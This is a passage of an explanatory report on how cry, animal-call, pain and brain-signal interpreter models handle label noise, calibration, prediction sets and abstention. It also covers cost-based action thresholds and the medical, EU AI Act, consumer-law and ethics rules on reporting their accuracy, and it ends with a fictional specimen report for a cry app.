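| Discomfort | 15 | Discomfort | Discomfort | Discomfort |
| Discomfort | 5 | Hunger | Discomfort | Discomfort |

Because the labels are right for only 75 cries, the perfect model scores 75% against them, while the model that learned the labels scores 95% and is wrong about every lonely baby. That model could even answer "hunger" with 100% confidence and be perfectly calibrated against the labels, because parents wrote "hunger" every time it gave that answer, although a quarter of those babies were lonely.

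*Domain-Agnostic Causal-Aware Audio Transformer for Infant Cry Classification* (2025) reports 97.6% accuracy on cry types that include "pain" and "belly pain". A model that recognized the true causes of the cries could score that high only if nearly all the labels were right, so readers need evidence about the labels before they can infer much about babies from the score.

### Returning a set of answers

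A system can also indicate uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction guarantees that this set contains the right label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies the method to speech. Here is how it would work for a cry model, using 99 labelled cries kept out of training.

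1. For each of the 99 cries, subtract the probability that the model gave to the labelled cause from 1. A high result means that the model had considered the label unlikely.
2. Sort the results and take the 90th lowest. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. For a new cry, return every cause for which the result would be 0.72 or less, meaning every cause with a probability of at least 28%.

If the model scores a cry as 70% hunger, 20% discomfort and 10% loneliness, the answer is only "hunger", but if the scores are closer together, such as 38%, 33% and 29%, the answer lists all three.

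A near-chance classifier, like the one in the home study, would usually return all three causes. If a model guessed at random and the causes were equally common, a set of two would contain the right one two thirds of the time, so reaching 90% coverage would take an average of 2.7 causes per set. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) similarly found that weaker language models needed larger sets for the same coverage. An app that answered "hunger, discomfort or loneliness" to most cries would accurately reflect what it could detect, but it would be hard to sell.

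Small prediction sets are useful when the signal is good. *MyoGestic*, which decodes intended movements from the muscle signals of people with spinal cord injuries, treats a prediction as certain only when its set contains a single movement.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. It also covers only the average across cases. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of spinal scans, warns that coverage may be lower for some groups of patients. If a cry app's sets were always right for nine babies and always wrong for a tenth, coverage across the ten would still be 90%. A newborn whose voice is unlike any in the calibration data could be the one whose sets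 are always wrong.

A new microphone changes the model's input, so a cutoff of 28% may no longer give 90% coverage. Wu tested cry models across datasets when they only had to separate pain from everything else. For the five sets of sound features tested, the average macro-F1 was 19% to 35% lower on other datasets than on the one used for training. A change of species can be worse, because a list of labels made for dogs may not include the right one for a fox.

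Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels matter in conformal prediction. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that users should feel safe with noisy labels in general, because the errors usually make the prediction sets larger than necessary. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that the true coverage can be either higher or lower than the intended level. According to *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024), the coverage guarantee applies only to the noisy labels unless further assumptions are made.

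The reassuring view applies best to random errors. In the invented example of 100 cries, a system could return "hunger" for the hungry and lonely babies and "hunger or discomfort" for the rest. Its answers would include every label the parents wrote but only 80% of the actual causes, and never loneliness. Caregivers probably make consistent errors like labelling loneliness as hunger, because they tend to try milk first.

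### Sounds that fit no label

Conformal prediction can also flag an input that resembles nothing in the training data. Some versions compare the input with the training examples of each label and return an empty set if it matches none of them. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) counts this as an abstention. The cry model above could never return an empty set, because softmax always gives the most likely of the three causes at least 33%, which is above the 28% cutoff.

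Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, note that wildlife classifiers remain overconfident on classes they were not trained on. Their method measures how far an input is from the average training example of the nearest class and checks whether this measurement agrees with the softmax output. It works on an existing classifier without retraining.

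Choosing a cutoff for abstention is easier with examples of inputs that ought to fall below it. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) describes a system that assigns calls to five ecotypes (distinct populations of the species) and labels a call "Unassigned" when the system's calibrated confidence is too low. The researchers set the cutoff using Canadian recordings in which annotators had recognised a killer whale but not named its ecotype. Developers of cry apps could set theirs using cries for which parents found no cause. The French team left these cries out of its analysis.

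*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, distinguishes an absence of evidence from conflicting evidence. Either can lower confidence, but they call for different responses. If evidence is missing because a sensor has slipped off a patient's head, somebody needs to put it back. When the evidence conflicts, as it did for the woman whose gaze wavered between "S" and "T", the device should show both options.

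### Keeping the disagreement

Most datasets reduce several people's opinions to one label by majority vote. Researchers can instead keep the share of people who chose each option. In an example from *VoxEmo* (2026), a test suite for speech models, one of five listeners hears "neutral", two hear "angry" and two hear "sad", so the label becomes 20% neutral, 40% angry and 40% sad.

Giordano and colleagues compared models trained on only the winning vote with models trained on all five votes. Both picked the winning emotion about equally often, but training on all the votes cut the Brier score against the listeners' shares from 0.236 to 0.162. This version of the score adds up the squared gaps for every emotion, so it isn't comparable with the ten-cry example. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) likewise concludes that preserving disagreement can improve the probabilities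 but may not improve classification.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can penalise a model for representing disagreement correctly. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of sentences, each judged by 100 people, who often disagreed. An ideal model that output the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, because its top answer always matched the majority, making it 100% accurate, but its average confidence was only about 75%. An ordinary language model had a better (lower) ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

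A spread-out prediction doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) trained a model with the same artificial spread around every label. The spread of the model's predictions was only weakly related to how much people disagreed, and the paper warns against treating that spread as calibrated uncertainty.

Listeners' votes are also only opinions about the speaker. All five listeners agreed on 1,792 of the Italian clips, and each time they named the emotion the actor had been asked to perform. But actors try to make an emotion recognisable. Five adults who agree that a baby sounds hungry may only share an assumption.

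### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Some of the most detailed calibration results come from bioacoustics, though they concern only whether a particular bird species called. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen et al., 2025) tested four models on eight sets of expert-labelled field recordings. One model, Perch v2, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.9% on the pooled recordings, but its ECE on individual datasets ranged from 1.4% to 22.5%. A single published figure can therefore be a poor guide to how well calibrated a model is in a particular forest. The model that ranked species best was overconfident overall, while Perch v2 was underconfident. Adjusting each species' scores using ten minutes of labelled sound from the same dataset improved calibration in nearly every case. The adjustment combined temperature scaling with a constant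 that shifts all the scores up or down.

Nobody can calibrate confidence about an animal's feelings in the same way. An expert can listen to a ten-minute recording from a new forest and list the birds, but observing a new cat for ten minutes doesn't give testers a list of its emotions to calibrate against.

In clinical decoding, a tester can know the right answer by telling people what to say. Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, recorded EEG from healthy adults as they spoke 12 words and phrases, including "pain" and "help me", or rested. Averaging the outputs of 32 small networks gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.6%, compared with 6.8% for a standard network. The system was right 70.9% of the time when it always answered and 87% when it answered only the half of trials with the highest confidence.

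On those figures, a system that always answers gets about 71 of 100 attempts right and 29 wrong. One that answers only half gets about 43 or 44 right and 6 or 7 wrong, so it withholds some 27 correct messages to avoid about 22 errors. That is not worth it if the message is "help me", unless the device asks the person to try again. The participants were also speaking aloud, so muscle activity that a paralysed patient lacks may have contributed to the result, even though the team cleaned the data.

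Other decoders are much worse calibrated. Four EEG decoders for controlling robots had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 22% and 41% in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025). *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that widely used brain-to-text decoders are systematically overconfident, even when wrong. It traces the problem to the usual training method, which rewards overconfidence as a way to work out when each sound begins. A different training method improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

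A language model or other source of context can make the remaining errors harder to spot. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, matched three-second recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to the speech people were hearing, choosing from 1,464 candidates. Adding context from earlier in the recording raised accuracy from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence by how far the top candidate scored above the runner-up.

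When the right candidate had started in second or third place, a bigger lead usually meant that context had corrected the error. But when it had started between 21st and 50th, a bigger lead more often meant that the answer was still wrong, because context had lifted one wrong candidate well above another. Keeping the brain's score and the context's score separate increased the share of recordings the system could respond to from 56.7% to 74.5%, with 92% of its answer sets containing the right candidate.

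The reliability of pain estimates still depends on the group tested. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.1% on a set of adult recordings. Its estimates could differ from the reference scores by up to about 2.5 points in either direction for newborns, compared with 1.6 for adults.

### How sure is sure enough to act?

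Suppose a patient who can't speak is in pain with probability *p*. Acting when there is no pain has a cost, C_false, and failing to act when there is pain has a cost, C_miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

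The costs in this table are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Action | C_false | C_miss | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse checks the patient for a source of pain | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Doctor tries a painkiller | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Nurse writes "she is in pain" in the notes | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Pet app suggests checking the cat's paws and appetite | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Pet app displays "your cat is in pain" | 10 | 5 | 67% |
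| Pet app displays "I missed you" | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |

If the probability of pain is 10%, the nurse should check the patient but should not write that she is in pain. Among 1,000 such patients, that statement would be false for 900, and later readers might treat the wrong problem. The check is still worthwhile because it takes a minute and 100 of the patients would be in pain. Leaving the statement out does little harm as long as someone checks, and the nurse can write "possible pain; checked for a cause".

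The formula also sets a standard for reassurance. If a 2% chance of pain justifies a check, a system's output is a reason to skip the check only if it gives at least a 98% probability of no pain. A pet app that outputs "content, 90%" falls well short of the 95% that the table would require. An owner loses almost nothing if an app never displays "I missed you", so even a small harm from misleading people justifies a very high threshold for displaying it.

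All this requires *p* to be the probability of the state, accounting for how common it is among such patients, not the probability of a label. Developers can't move a cutoff from one model to another without recalibrating. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) points out that two raters who rank everyone identically can still disagree at a fixed cutoff if they use the scale differently.

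The harm from an error also changes with use. Staff on a ward that gets a hundred false alerts a night will start to ignore them, which raises C_false for every further alert. People may also reasonably disagree about how harmful an error is. A patient's family may weigh drowsiness from a painkiller differently than a doctor would.

### Precaution and its critics

Sometimes nobody can put a credible number on *p*, for instance when the question is whether a crab can feel pain at all. For such cases, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) proposed in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* that good experimental evidence of one credible indicator of sentience in one species should be enough to bring that species' whole order under animal protection law. Waiting for certainty would leave the animals unprotected, and the resulting harm could be severe.

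Responding to other researchers' comments on the proposal, Birch accepted in *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017) that one indicator may sometimes call for urgent investigation instead of immediate protection. For an interpreter model, the equivalent is prompting someone to check a patient instead of announcing that she is in pain. Birch's argument is about which animals can feel anything, so it doesn't support claims about what a particular call means. It supports acting on a possibility, but it doesn't justify an app displaying "your crab is suffering".

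The economist Yew-Kwang Ng largely agreed with Birch but thought precaution should be justified by maximising expected net welfare. On that view, precaution means applying the cost threshold above with a high C_miss. In *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, Seth and Dienes (2017) proposed combining several sources of evidence using Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely a result is under one hypothesis than another. If the probability of sentience starts at 10% and a result is three times as likely in a sentient animal, the probability rises to 25%. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to choose the starting probability.

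Farhan Lakhany argues that Birch's later framework, in the book *The edge of sentience*, can't both stay neutral between theories of consciousness and guide action. Birch accepts that reasonable people may believe all living things are conscious. If that view alone made an organism a candidate for protection, bacteria would qualify and the framework couldn't guide action. If scientific evidence is also necessary, the framework is no longer neutral. The objection is serious for a claim of strict neutrality, but much less so for someone deciding whether to check a silent patient for pain, because that decision doesn't require a theory that covers bacteria.

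Precaution can also demand too much. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) raises the worry that insects are so numerous that even a small chance they suffer could outweigh human interests, if people simply multiplied that chance by the number of insects. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) defends a threshold for action instead. The framework uses eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour, and the paper suggests changes that would produce fewer false positives while keeping it precautionary.

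## Reporting standards and law

No published standard appears to cover interpreter models specifically, so the developer of a cry app or a pet translator has no specific duty to publish a calibration error or an abstention rate. OpenGlobalRights' *Listening to the more-than-human world*, an article about draft principles for animal communication technology, found no ready-made standard to adapt and no regulation beyond the committees that oversee the care of research animals. Interspecies Internet says the proceedings of its 2024 workshop, *Animals in Translation*, establish "new standards for the field", but its page *Building the Future of Interspecies Communication* lists shared standards for exchanging data as still in the design phase. The professional statements on assisted spelling address who wrote a message, but they were a response to human helpers.

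Several existing rules apply to some interpreter models, depending on whether the developer publishes a study, makes a medical claim, or names an emotion.

### Medical reporting guidelines

Medical journals often ask authors to complete a checklist showing where a paper reports each essential detail. STARD is the usual checklist for studies of how accurately a test identifies a condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to AI. Authors must state what the test is for and how it fits into existing care.

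The central item is the reference standard, the best available way to establish whether someone has the condition. Authors must describe it, justify it, and say whether the people applying it knew the result of the test under study. For birth asphyxia, the reference standard could be a blood test and an examination. For an app that labels a baby's cry "hungry", the developer would have to write that it was a parent's opinion, or whether feeding stopped the crying. If the parents had already seen the app's answer, the developer would have to disclose that too. Readers would learn more from these details than from the advertised accuracies of 80% to 95%.

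The items in *Completed STARD checklist* include a table of the test's results against the reference standard and a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. An app that matches the label on 19 of 20 cries can advertise 95% accuracy, but the interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. Testing more cries narrows it, though by less than the count suggests if they come from few babies. Suppose 20 babies supply 20 cries each, and the app's successes have a correlation of 0.5 within each baby. The 400 cries then carry about as much information as

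400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 38

independent cries, and the interval is still roughly 82% to 99%.

Under TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers report how they assessed calibration and give results for important groups, which for a cry model could include premature babies. They also describe who judged the outcome, if it required judgement. DECIDE-AI is a checklist for early studies of AI systems that advise clinicians. It would suit a trial of whether nurses stop checking patients whose pain an app has scored as "mild".

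A complete report can still describe a weak test. The PainChek study by Mak and colleagues could satisfy every checklist item with the Abbey Pain Scale as its reference standard, but its result would still show only agreement with an observer. The checklists set no minimum accuracy, and they apply only to papers. Gary Collins, who led the work on TRIPOD+AI, notes in his slides *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) that a paper is often the only tangible evidence that a study took place. Many cry apps and pet translators have no paper, only an app-store listing.

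### When an app is a medical device

Device law applies whether or not anyone publishes a study. In the United States, whether it covers a product depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the law excludes software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its policy on general wellness products in January 2026, and its training slides say the revision clarifies when products with non-invasive sensors can qualify. The new guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

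An app that labels a cry "hungry" is probably not a medical device, because it does not identify a disease. An app that flags possible asphyxia offers a diagnosis and would need the FDA's permission before sale. Pain classifiers are harder to categorize. A pain score that nurses use to decide on painkillers has a medical purpose, but a developer could sell much the same classifier to parents as a guide to "comfort" and argue that it is a wellness product.

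That argument failed for Owlet, whose sock measured a baby's pulse and blood oxygen. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) cites the FDA's October 2021 warning letter to the company. The FDA considered the sock a medical device because it alerted parents to readings outside set limits. Owlet stopped selling it in the United States and later obtained authorisation for a successor.

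Device law does not match scrutiny to the strength of the evidence. "Hungry" is a specific claim that classifiers have supported barely better than chance on careful tests, yet it avoids review. "Asphyxia" faces review even though it has much better labels. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent physical harm, since a wrong "hungry" usually leads only to an unnecessary feed. However, users cannot assume that anyone has checked the output of a system that makes no medical claim.

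The American definition of a device also covers products for animals, but the FDA does not require makers of veterinary devices to obtain clearance before selling them. A collar that displays "your cat is in pain" could therefore be sold without any review of the evidence for that claim.

### "Sad baby", "baby in pain" and "sad dog" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring the emotions or intentions of human beings from their biometric data. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Similar outputs from one phone could therefore have quite different legal consequences.

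| Output | Emotion recognition under the Act? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "Your baby is sad" | Yes, if the system infers it from the baby's voice, face or body | High-risk duties for the developer from 2 December 2027 |
| "Your baby is in pain" | No, because pain is a physical state | Medical-device law if the purpose is medical, plus high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 if the device needs an outside assessment |
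| "Your baby is hungry" | Probably not, because hunger resembles pain and fatigue | Probably no high-risk duties |
| "Your dog is sad" | No, because a dog is not a natural person | No emotion-recognition duties |

The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation also exempts products already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore release a "sad baby" app in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties.

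The European Commission reads the definition broadly. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count voice, heartbeat, eye movements and EEG as possible sources of biometric data. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. Calling anger an "angry attitude" doesn't take a system outside the definition, but dropping "sad" from a cry app's labels and keeping "hungry", "tired" and "in pain" could. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

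The definition of an emotion recognition system does not cover inferences from text. If a woman using a communication aid selects the symbols for "sister" and "visit" and a language model adds "I'm upset", the aid has attributed an emotion to her without using biometric data. If it had inferred from her face that she was upset, it would be an emotion recognition system. Speech implants may also fall within the definition, because a decoder that works out what someone is trying to say arguably infers an intention from brain signals. The draft's examples of emotion recognition, which involve areas such as aggression, customers' moods and gaming, include no communication aids.

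The duties that apply to high-risk systems would improve some of what developers publish. Developers of these systems must make their data as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. But a developer could still meet the accuracy requirement by reporting how often the system agrees with parents' guesses, so the instructions would also need to name the source of the labels.

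The Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions has applied since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets the exception narrowly, limiting therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark (the maker's declaration that a device meets EU requirements) and excluding the monitoring of general wellbeing. The ban protects pupils of any age. A special school that wanted to label a non-speaking pupil "anxious" from his face or heart rate would generally need a certified device. Whether the ban covers nurseries is less clear, because the guidelines describe educational institutions as normally accredited and able to issue certificates.

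The guidelines justify the ban partly by doubts about the science, citing the review of facial expressions by Barrett and colleagues, and partly by the power that employers and schools hold. Babies and care-home residents depend on other people at least as much as employees do, but the ban does not stop a care home from inferring its residents' emotions, just as it does not stop a call centre from analysing its customers' voices. The ban also applies regardless of accuracy, so a poor system is legal in a living room while a well-tested one may be illegal in a classroom, even if it could have revealed distress that staff had missed.

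Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have also had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* adds that they must do so by the first exposure and that giving notice does not make an illegal use legal. The compliance company TrustArc says the final guidelines call for special consideration of children and people with disabilities. However, a newborn cannot understand a notice, and parents using an app at home have no duty to give one, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. Organisations also need to disclose only that the system is operating, not how often it is right.

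Developers must also add machine-readable marks to generated text, and those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This could apply to a pet translator that writes "I missed you". Systems that don't substantially alter what the user entered are exempt, so a communication aid that only corrects spelling would not need to mark its output. An aid that turns "sister" and "visit" into "My sister visited and it was lovely!" might need to. A listener could learn from the mark that AI wrote the sentence, but not whether the visit was lovely.

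### Accuracy claims and consumer law

Consumer-protection law covers all four outputs in the table, including "your dog is sad", because it concerns what companies tell buyers. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* notes that wellness trackers outside the FDA's authority still carry other legal risks. American law prohibits deceptive claims, and EU law lets authorities require traders to support factual claims with evidence.

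The most useful precedent is a 2025 case about software that detects AI-written text. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Workado had advertised its detector as 98% accurate, while independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy. The underlying model was trained to classify academic writing. Under the settlement, Workado may not make claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

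A cry app has a similar problem if it scores 95% on recordings from a few families and is then advertised as 95% accurate for any baby. Testers can know who wrote a text, but they cannot know why a newborn is crying. A regulator would not need to know why, because it could ask the company for its evidence and show that the evidence concerned parents' labels. The same approach would work for the pet collar advertised as nearly 95% accurate, whose maker had offered buyers no data.

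Consumer law usually applies only after a product is on sale, and regulators can pursue only some of the many products available. A company can also avoid making a testable claim about accuracy. MeowTalk's figure of 280 million meows analysed could be true even if the app misinterpreted them, and a label such as "for entertainment" may protect a developer even if owners take the output seriously.

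### Interpretation in animal research ethics

The PEPP Framework, published in November 2025, is the main ethical framework for animal communication technology. It comes from César Rodríguez-Garavito's More-Than-Human Life (MOTH) Program at New York University, whose *Technology & Ecology* page describes it as twelve principles under four headings: Prepare, Engage, Prevent and Protect. According to Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral*, which summarises the accompanying report, "Prepare" calls for rigorous scientific design and ethical oversight before anyone deploys a tool. "Engage" calls for wide consultation, including with Indigenous knowledge holders. "Prevent" places the burden of justification on whoever introduces a risk, and "Protect" concerns the animals' autonomy, dignity and interests.

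Most of this is about welfare. Mongabay's *Scientists call for ethics rules as AI fuels animal communication research* (2026) likewise presents the framework as a response to the harm poorly regulated research can do to animals. On interpretation, Bioneers shares Zengiaro's worry about human categories and adds that translation tools may favour signals that seem familiar to people. The warning is sound, but it does not include a way for developers to check whether a particular translation has this bias.

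An OpenGlobalRights article describes an earlier draft, with 18 principles under five headings, and explains four of them: precaution, the animal's best interests, autonomy and data governance. None of the four includes a test of whether a translation is correct, although two depend on such a test. Under the autonomy principle, for instance, researchers should stop when an animal shows distress or unwillingness, so they need a valid way to recognise both. The article also gives a hypothetical case in which whales' "messages of distress" about noise persuade a court to change shipping routes. The court would first need to know how researchers had established that the calls expressed distress.

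Mistranslation can also hide suffering. Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals* warns that people could use translation devices to obscure suffering on factory farms. A barn monitor that labels calls "content" could hide it unintentionally if its developer never measured how often the monitor missed distress.

Guidance for journalists is at an earlier stage. *The responsible media representation of artificial intelligence for non-human animal communication*, a proposal for doctoral research, aims to develop guidelines and lists risks such as "Disneyfied stereotypes" and the encouragement of ecotourism. It suggests framing stories around the animals' interests instead. That could improve coverage, but a sympathetic story can overstate what a call means as easily as a sensational one. A more direct rule would be to match the headline to the level of claim. For the elephant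 study, this rule would allow "Elephants respond more to calls first addressed to them" but not "Elephants have names for each other like people do".

### A specimen report for a cry interpreter

The specimen below combines these sources with the studies in earlier sections. No organisation has adopted it, and the app and all its figures are fictional. The entries on intended use, labels and results follow STARD and STARD-AI, and those on calibration and subgroups follow TRIPOD+AI. The split by baby and the noise test come from research on cries and brain signals. The wording rules reflect device and consumer law, where much depends on what the maker claims.

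| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To prompt a carer to check a crying baby aged 6 to 12 weeks |
| Level of claim | Arousal and valence ("severe distress"), with pain only as a possibility |
| Source of labels | "Severe" for the first minute after a vaccination, "milder" for crying while a parent undressed the baby in the same room |
| Split by individual | 240 babies for training and calibration; 60 others for testing, from a clinic that supplied no training data |
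| Result against chance | Balanced accuracy of 85% when the app answered (95% interval 77% to 92%, calculated by resampling whole babies); 50% for always giving the same answer |
| Result on noise | Of 200 recordings with no baby, no answer for 194 and "severe distress" for 6 |
| Calibration on new babies | Average confidence of 91% for "severe distress"; correct in 44 of 50 cases (88%) |
| Subgroups | Only 5 premature babies in the test, so no evidence of accuracy for them |
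| Abstention rate | 24 of 120 test recordings (20%) |
| Permitted wording | "This cry resembles cries recorded just after an injection. Check your baby for a source of pain." If the app finds no match: "This does not rule out pain." |
| Wording not permitted | "Your baby is in pain", "88% chance of pain", "Your baby is not in pain", "Your baby is hungry" |

The report would also give the full results, because an average can hide which cries the app missed.

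| Situation | "Severe distress" | "Milder distress" | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a vaccination | 44 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| While undressing | 6 | 38 | 16 | 60 |

The app flagged 44 of the 60 vaccination recordings (73%) and 6 of the 60 undressing recordings (10%). Half the test recordings followed an injection, but pain is much rarer at home. If 5% of the cries that parents recorded were due to pain, 1,000 recordings would produce about 37 correct flags and 95 false ones, so 28% of the flags would be correct. If the share were 0.2%, as parents reported in the French home study, about 1 flag in 70 would be correct.

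The specimen therefore prohibits "88% chance of pain" even though 88% of the flags in the test were correct. Before showing parents any percentage, the developer would have to find out how often pain causes the cries that people record with the app.
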